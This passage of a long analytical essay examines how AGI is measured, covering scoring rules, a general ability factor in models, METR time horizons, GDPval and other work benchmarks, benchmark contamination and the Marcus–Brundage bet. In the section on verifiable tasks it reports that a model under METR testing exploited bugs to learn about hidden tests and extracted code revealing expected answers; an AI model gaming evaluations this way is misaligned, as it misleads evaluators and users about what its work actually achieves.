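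Fourati's preferred score averages results across a range of rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He supports it by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things on different scales, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

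But he is right that the weakest ability matters a great deal under the stricter rules. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its average would go from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would go from zero to about 54%.

A scoring rule can also be too strict. Fourati applied the geometric mean within each domain as well, and GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to about 1%, because it had full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. We don't conclude that people can hardly hear because they can't keep a beat. Using the lowest ability score as the overall score has the same problem, because a person who has been deaf from birth might score close to zero for auditory processing but obviously has general intelligence.

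A good rule would therefore be strict about the abilities that general intelligence requires and lenient about the rest, but no formula can determine which abilities are required. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. All three rules give the same result for a system that scores 100% on every ability, so the choice of rule matters only for claims that a model has partly or nearly achieved general intelligence.

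### Are equal weights justified?

The argument for equal weights is that they reward breadth and that any other choice would also need a justification. But the score still depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. McGrew has one domain for long-term memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues have two, so long-term memory counts for 20% of their total. If those two were merged and the resulting nine domains weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

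The weights within the domains are harder to defend. Transcribing speech is worth four points, deduction two and planning one. A model can therefore gain more points by learning to transcribe speech than by learning both to deduce and to plan, though few people would call transcription the bigger step towards AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the list of abilities from the method of scoring them. Psychologists settled on the list before anyone had a model's scores, so a company can't drop the abilities its model lacks. People who were thinking about AI chose the tests, pass marks and weights later. A century of research on human abilities therefore supports the list much better than it supports the score of 57.

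### Do abilities that go together in people go together in models?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, usually called *g*, which is one reason a person's bar exam score indicates more than their knowledge of law. If models had such a factor too, a few good scores would be evidence of many other abilities.

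Researchers can look for one by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this method, cautions that the analogy with people is mathematical and not cognitive.

Most of the studies find a dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier ones. A study of 29 models found several related factors, including comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) later found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* put it at 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Even in that study, scores on a programming test and a hard knowledge test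 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

So scores on common benchmarks are correlated, but there is a simple explanation. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Samples of models likewise mix small, old ones with large, new ones, and a model with more training usually does better at everything. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A fairer test would compare models of about the same size and age.

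The result may also reflect the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many of them measure the same thing, which is as plausible an explanation of the 75% as a general ability in the models.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that a general factor in models has nothing in common with the human one. It attributes the factor in models to training data, network design, sensitivity to prompts and the way text is split into tokens. The paper presents this as a theorem but gives little more than a list of possible causes. Its data do illustrate a limitation of factor analysis, which relies on differences between test-takers. All eight models got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and a test on which everyone gets the same score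 contributes nothing to the analysis.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so no correlation between the two models' scores could have revealed that this ability was missing. GPT-5's combination of full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A high score on one written exam is decent evidence that a model will do well on another, but poor evidence that it has the abilities examiners can take for granted in people.

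### One number for everything

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single scale should summarize them reasonably well. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

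The index is good for comparing models and tracking progress over time. Unlike the AGI score, it covers many recent models, and it also includes margins of error. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points either way, so the lead was too small to tell reliably which model was better.

But the index doesn't define a score for human-level ability. A rise from 126 to 162 shows that models have become much better at what the benchmarks test, but not whether any of them can remember an address until the next day.

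## Measuring whether models can do people's work

A model can lead Epoch's index and still be unable to hold a job, and OpenAI's economic definition of AGI roughly requires that ability. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing it directly by giving machines the jobs people do for a living and scoring them on the share they can do acceptably. His employment test is one of the proposals that AGI Society compares with GPT-6 Astra's results.

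A full test of whether models can do people's work would place a model in hundreds of occupations for months. Researchers test smaller pieces of work instead, but a model that succeeds at the pieces may still fail at the whole job. If a job takes ten steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), unless someone catches the mistakes along the way.

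### One piece of work at a time

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on single work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

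The human baseline is an expert's version of the same product. Graders from the occupation compare the two without knowing which is the model's. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 38.8% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 70.9%, according to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74.1%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so newer models may well do better.

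Because ties count toward the score, a model that is as good as the experts would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of the tasks, each would win 40% and score 60%. GPT-5.2 scored higher than 60%. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it designed the test and makes some of the models, although a Claude model from its competitor Anthropic held first place before GPT-5.2.

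The bigger limitation is that every task comes with a written brief. At work, someone has to notice that a report is needed, find the figures and ask the colleague who knows why last year's were wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, so some of the skill a job requires probably goes into writing the brief. Senior managers spend much of the day deciding which documents other people should write, and these tasks don't test that, so they don't support Towards AI's comparison of GPT-5.2 to a "senior manager".

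### A complete freelance project

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on larger pieces of work. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client would need. Human graders then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

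The best agent in the original study managed this for 2.5% of the projects. That was in October 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But GDPval came out at almost the same time, and the best models tested on it were already approaching the experts, so progress between the two tests can't explain the gap between their results.

The projects were longer, taking a freelancer about 29 hours on average, and many required video or 3D models, which LLMs handled badly. The grading was also stricter, because a nearly finished project counted as a failure. Someone who read only one of these studies in 2025 would have gotten a very wrong idea of how much paid work AI could do.

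### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put short and long tasks on one scale. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

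Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The human times come from contractors with about five years' relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful contractors' times. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

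The times for long tasks are less reliable. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take people at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

A model attempts each task several times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- **p** is the predicted chance of success.
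- **t** is the time the task takes a person.
- **h** is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives ½.
- **β** (beta) is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Software finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. Similar tasks each get less weight, so that twenty near-copies don't dominate the result.

### Why 12 hours becomes 70 minutes

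Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, belong to a different model. They match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The calculation is easier with odds. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, and the curve reaches those odds when:

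$$\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta} = 4$$

Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. That makes h/t equal to 4 to the power of 1/0.6, or about 10. The task therefore has to be about ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and 12 hours divided by 10 is 72 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
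| 72 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because Opus 4.6's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising it from 50% to 80% requires a much shorter task. If the curve were steeper, with a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be six hours.

The slope is also the fragile part of the calculation, because a few careless failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. To show this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better.

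Other reasonable choices also change the estimates. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rough correction for errors in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, a ratio of six instead of ten. Requiring more reliability clearly shortens the horizon a lot, but nobody knows by exactly what factor.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks even when it averages 50%. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who found out which tasks the model always completed could use it for those with some confidence.

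### A working week, if a program can check the result

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of METR's test, published in November 2026, that adds longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

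This fits the older figures. At that rate, February's 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. If Astra's curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of only about four hours at 80%.

Models did less well on the new tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because training works best on problems with checkable answers, whereas even experts need time to decide whether a research idea was good.

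A model's work can also pass an automatic check without being good enough to use. *SWE-bench*, a widely used coding benchmark, runs a project's tests on a model's changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

Some models pass by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited bugs to find out about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Cheating takes some skill, but an employer who asked for a working program would not be satisfied with one that only appeared to work.

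Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) put them at 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These figures are for older models, and computer use has improved a lot since, but a time horizon of a working week in programming still doesn't imply one that long in any other kind of work.

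### Office software and professional tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on three tests closer to office work. The table compares these scores with those of OpenAI's previous model and the best Claude model it lists for each test.

| Test | What the agent does | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
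| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

The OSWorld figure overstates performance, because it includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without the internet. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, and a customer won't always get that result.

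Wu compares these scores with Astra's 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and concludes that the model still fails often when a process is long and its goal is vague. That is probably right, but the scores are weak evidence for it because OpenAI gives no human baselines. A typical office worker might also score below 50% on AutomationBench. METR's judgment tasks are better evidence because people did some of the same work.

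GDPx, a newer and even harder test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. They criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to matter far more in some fields than in others.

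That is a sensible way to compare leading models but a poor test of the economic definition of AGI, which is about most work. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate, for example. Its scores also depend on what models are allowed to do, because safety filters stop some models from attempting certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The employer doesn't get the work whether a model refuses or fails, but a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't have done it.

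### Real employers and real businesses

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work". Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lead its capabilities index.

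An employer judging its own kind of work knows what a good result looks like, and many benchmark designers don't. But Epoch is only one research organization. Its employees are also specialists, so a model could do worse than them and still do better than a typical adult.

Running a business is a harder test because nobody specifies the tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about park and water projects that local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

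Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. His experiment therefore shows that the model can plan a business, but it didn't test whether the model can run one. He adds that he would also doubt a human who promised him all this for 20 minutes a month.

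An AI agent ran a shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in four months, Huxiu reports. It fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so the loss alone is weak evidence that the agent managed badly. The late rent is stronger evidence, because paying rent on time takes no business talent.

### Productivity and jobs

If models can do a large part of people's work, the people who use them should get more done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial that randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

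Random assignment makes it unlikely that better workers happened to use the better model. But the trial covered only one programming task, and a person directed the work in every case. It also compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

The evidence on employment is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both could be true if companies hire experienced people to direct AI and fewer beginners for the work it now does. Neither finding isolates the effect of AI, though. Growing companies may be more willing both to hire and to buy new software.

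### Why high scores can leave jobs in place

Part of the answer is that real goals are often unclear. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. A company could save months of work this way and still need someone with Mollick's taste.

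Models can get better at asking what people want. Huxiu describes a test in which someone changing careers wanted a job-hunting website. OpenAI's earlier model built one in 13 minutes, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Progress isn't steady, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

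Test scores also leave out the time people spend checking a model's work. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and a model produces a good one 70% of the time. If the analyst can check it in two hours and has to start again when it is bad, the average is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 hours. The model halves the analyst's time on the report, but the company still needs the analyst. If checking takes seven hours, the average is ten hours and the model saves no time. Checking is quick for a program that either runs or crashes, but slow for a legal opinion, where the reader may have to look up every case.

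A job also includes things that aren't on any task list, such as calming an angry customer or taking the blame when something goes wrong. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he points out that this leaves out most jobs.

These are partly limits on what models can do, since a worker who needs constant checking is less able than one who doesn't. Slow adoption, however, doesn't show that a model lacks ability, because a company may have to rewrite contracts, connect old databases, satisfy a regulator and persuade its staff before it can use a model that is already good enough. American factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, although the motors worked from the start.

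The models also change faster than companies do. The best AutomationBench score by an OpenAI model rose from 18.1% to 41.4% in about two months, while a large company can easily spend a year on a trial. Employment figures from 2026 therefore mostly reflect what older models could do and how quickly managers acted on it. The low rate of replacement is weak evidence that current models can't do the work. Layoffs would also be weak evidence of the models' ability if managers made them because they believed the advertising.

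In a better test, an employer who wants to automate a job and faces no legal obstacle would give a model the whole job for several months, with the same access to colleagues and records as a new hire. The employer would count every hour people spent correcting the model.

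## Replacing worn-out tests with tests built on what models get wrong

A trial like that takes months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore still rely mostly on benchmarks, which are quick to run but wear out. A high score on a worn-out benchmark no longer shows much, so someone has to build a new test.

### Three ways a test wears out

Slowing progress is usually the first sign of saturation. Top scores bunch together, and all the models fail roughly the same questions. Some of those questions may be flawed rather than hard, so they are worth reading.

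Contamination leaves other traces. A model may be able to recite a test question or its official answer, solve a problem that the question alone doesn't give enough information to solve, or do worse on new questions of the same kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores dropped significantly on a fresh set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths.

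A test can also wear out even if no model has seen its questions, because developers keep choosing whatever raises the score. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model that would all get 80% on an endless supply of questions. On a test with 500 questions, luck moves each score by about 1.8 points (one standard deviation), so the best of the 20 will probably score about 83%. If the company releases that version and announces its score, the model will still get only about 80% on new questions. Bean and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its data instead of the general pattern.

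Developers can also train a model on thousands of their own questions written in the test's style. This is harder to detect, because the model will also do well on new questions that look like the old ones. A tester has to measure the same ability in a different format and see whether the score drops.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a while the standard test of whether models could do software engineering. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter unfair problems out of an older one.

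OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

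In most of the flawed problems, the hidden tests were too narrow. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. An engineer who fixed the bug but called the function something else would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest possible fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to it.

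OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

It is harder to say how much this raised the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the industry gained in six months. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the project added in a later release, so it was clearly using outside knowledge. But OpenAI doesn't show that the model did so on all 31, and a model could sometimes guess the name that a test required.

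The verdict is more credible because OpenAI was criticizing its own benchmark. Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors. The scores Epoch measured rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded the software around the models, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better model.

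The hidden tests were also too lenient in some ways, since human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed them. A test can underrate a model on some problems and overrate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a stopgap. It found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

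### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified got far more scrutiny than most benchmarks do. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They were checking construct validity, or whether each test measured what it was meant to. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
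- 53.4% gave evidence that the test was a valid measure.
- 32.4% compared models with a human baseline.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The 32.4% matters most for claims about AGI, which need a human baseline. The lack of statistics also matters, because a model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, larger than many leads that companies announce.

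Many benchmarks also reuse questions that people wrote for another purpose, which can subtly distort the results. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it would solve the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including several that people cite in arguments about AGI. These tests may be better or worse than the conference benchmarks.

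### Building a test from failures

One response to worn-out tests is to start from something that models still get wrong. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. A list of such things would be a good start for a new test, but turning it into one takes several steps:

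1. **Find failures.** Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the shop opens at nine, although the manager wrote earlier in the week that it would open at ten.
2. **Turn the failure into a type of task.** The general problem might be using information after someone has corrected it. The testers write a few hundred new examples in other settings, such as a changed train platform, a revised dose of medicine or a meeting that has moved.
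3. **Confirm that people succeed.** The testers give the examples to a representative group of adults. If people also keep turning up at the wrong platform, the task doesn't show a gap between models and people.
4. **Keep the examples private.** This protects against contamination, although a company's servers still receive the questions whenever someone tests its model, so the testers also need a promise that it won't keep them.
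5. **Retire the test once models beat it,** and start again with whatever they still get wrong.

Testers shouldn't skip the second step and just collect the questions that models failed, because one failure may be bad luck. If the chatbot handles 95% of the new examples correctly, it doesn't have much of a weakness, and the testers should look for another one.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the "residual gap"

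Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models of the time had answered it wrongly, so those models were bound to score very low on the finished exam. AGI Society lists a score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools, which is much too high to be luck.

The exam also doesn't meet the third condition. Its questions come from specialists in many fields, and hardly anyone could answer more than a few of them. A low score would show that a model falls short of all the specialists together, but it wouldn't count against a claim that the model matches an ordinary adult.

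ARC Prize follows the procedure more closely. It says its ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that they have to advance as AI does. It checks that people can finish each game, tests commercial models on games it doesn't publish, and has moved to a new version twice. When Astra nearly solved the third version with OpenAI's harness, ARC Prize was already considering what to test next.

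Measuring the residual gap is useful, but a test aimed at it leaves out nearly everything that models already do well. A score of 1% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that AI has covered 1% of the distance to AGI.

### How selection distorts the scores

Adversarial selection means building a test by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. It can make two equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

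| | Questions | Left after dropping everything A got right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 0 |
| Only A right | 100 | 0 |
| Only B right | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 300 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** |

On the 400 remaining questions, A scores 0% and B scores 25%. B looks better only because the testers used A to choose the questions. If they had used B, A would have led by the same margin.

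A's score will also rise if someone runs it again, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose A was certain to get 500 of the original questions right and 300 wrong, and had a 50% chance on each of the other 200. It got about 100 of those 200 wrong the first time, so the new test has about 400 questions. On a second run, A will get about 50 of them right and score about 12.5%. A company could report this as progress from zero, although the model hasn't changed.

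Suppose B is a person, and the testers keep only the questions that the person got right and the model got wrong. On the 100 questions left, the person scores 100% and the model 0%, even though they were equally good on the full set. The opposite selection would reverse the scores. So a test of what is "easy for people and hard for AI" can show that a gap exists, but the size of the gap in scores means very little.

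Building a test from questions that models get wrong also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 90% of the other 950 right will miss 95 of them and also be marked wrong on the 50. About a third of those 145 failures come from errors in the key, compared with 5% of the original questions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows this in practice. Epoch had estimated that 5–10% of the whole test had errors, but OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 59.4% of the problems that o3 often failed. The two groups of reviewers used different standards, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a harder coding test built from o3's failures would have consisted mostly of flawed problems.

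One fairly simple remedy is to leave the models used for selection out of the ranking, although a model with similar training will share many of the same mistakes and still be at a disadvantage. Another is to mix in a random sample of unfiltered questions, which shows how a model does on the ordinary range. The best remedy is the second step of the procedure, writing new examples of the same type, because nobody has selected those for failure and every model has a fair chance on them.

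### Moving the goalposts

Replacing each test as soon as a machine passes it will look to many people like moving the goalposts. The complaint is that critics name something machines can't do, then name something else once machines can do it.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting company Forrester, makes this complaint about Gary Marcus. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester notes that Marcus had helped to write a definition, the one with ten scored abilities, but now pointed to ten much harder tasks from a bet.

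The order of events doesn't support the charge very well. Marcus agreed to the bet in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out, so he didn't invent the bet in response to Astra. Forrester makes a stronger point when it says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Also, someone with two standards on record can always cite whichever one the latest model hasn't met.

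The usual reply to the complaint is that a test may turn out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, because it beat Kasparov and could do nothing but play chess. People's earlier belief about chess was not a good reason to call Deep Blue intelligent.

This reply is good when there is independent evidence that the system lacks the ability, as there was with Deep Blue, but much weaker when the only evidence against the test is that a machine has passed it. If a critic takes every success as proof that the test was bad, no result could change the critic's mind, and the claim that "this is not AGI" no longer depends on what the machine can do.

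Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, in the other direction. Marcus and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of that in 2023.

ARC Prize replaces its tests, but its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire and doesn't depend on any one test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its position when GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. But such a broad definition always leaves room for another test, and the search for failures has to end at some point. Shane Legg's proposal limits the search by giving the team looking for failures only a month or two.

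Forrester wrote its criteria in August 2025, so nobody can accuse it of choosing them to suit Astra, but that doesn't make them good. Its first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Most people who use the term AGI would call such a system narrow.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A bet makes both sides commit in advance. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years there, expected rapid progress, and Marcus didn't. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. They say that four are tasks for ordinary adults, two are for experts, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't label the tasks, but the order makes the grouping fairly clear:

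| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including the plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

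A system that did everything in the first two rows would score only six points and lose. To win, it would also need at least two from the last row, which very few people could manage. The bet is therefore a reasonable test of whether AI matches leading humans, but a system could lose it and still count as AGI by the standard of an ordinary adult.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000) for the bet to be fair to him.

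The terms address several disputes in advance. Ten separate systems, one for each task, wouldn't count, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges can accept a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage also clarified the task on proofs, so that a system now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all correctly.

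Other terms are still loose. "Pulitzer-caliber" and "almost any" leave a lot to the judges, whom the two men have to choose together.

The bet has just over a year to run. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. That was in September and is one side's view. At least three of the tasks now look closer than it suggests:

- **Video games.** Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3. They were small, though, and never tested reflexes, so they don't cover "almost any" game.
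- **Proofs.** AGI Society reports that an internal OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra formalized and verified it. This is the skill that the bet asks for, but on one proof instead of 20.
- **Discovery.** In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months.

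An early group of 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

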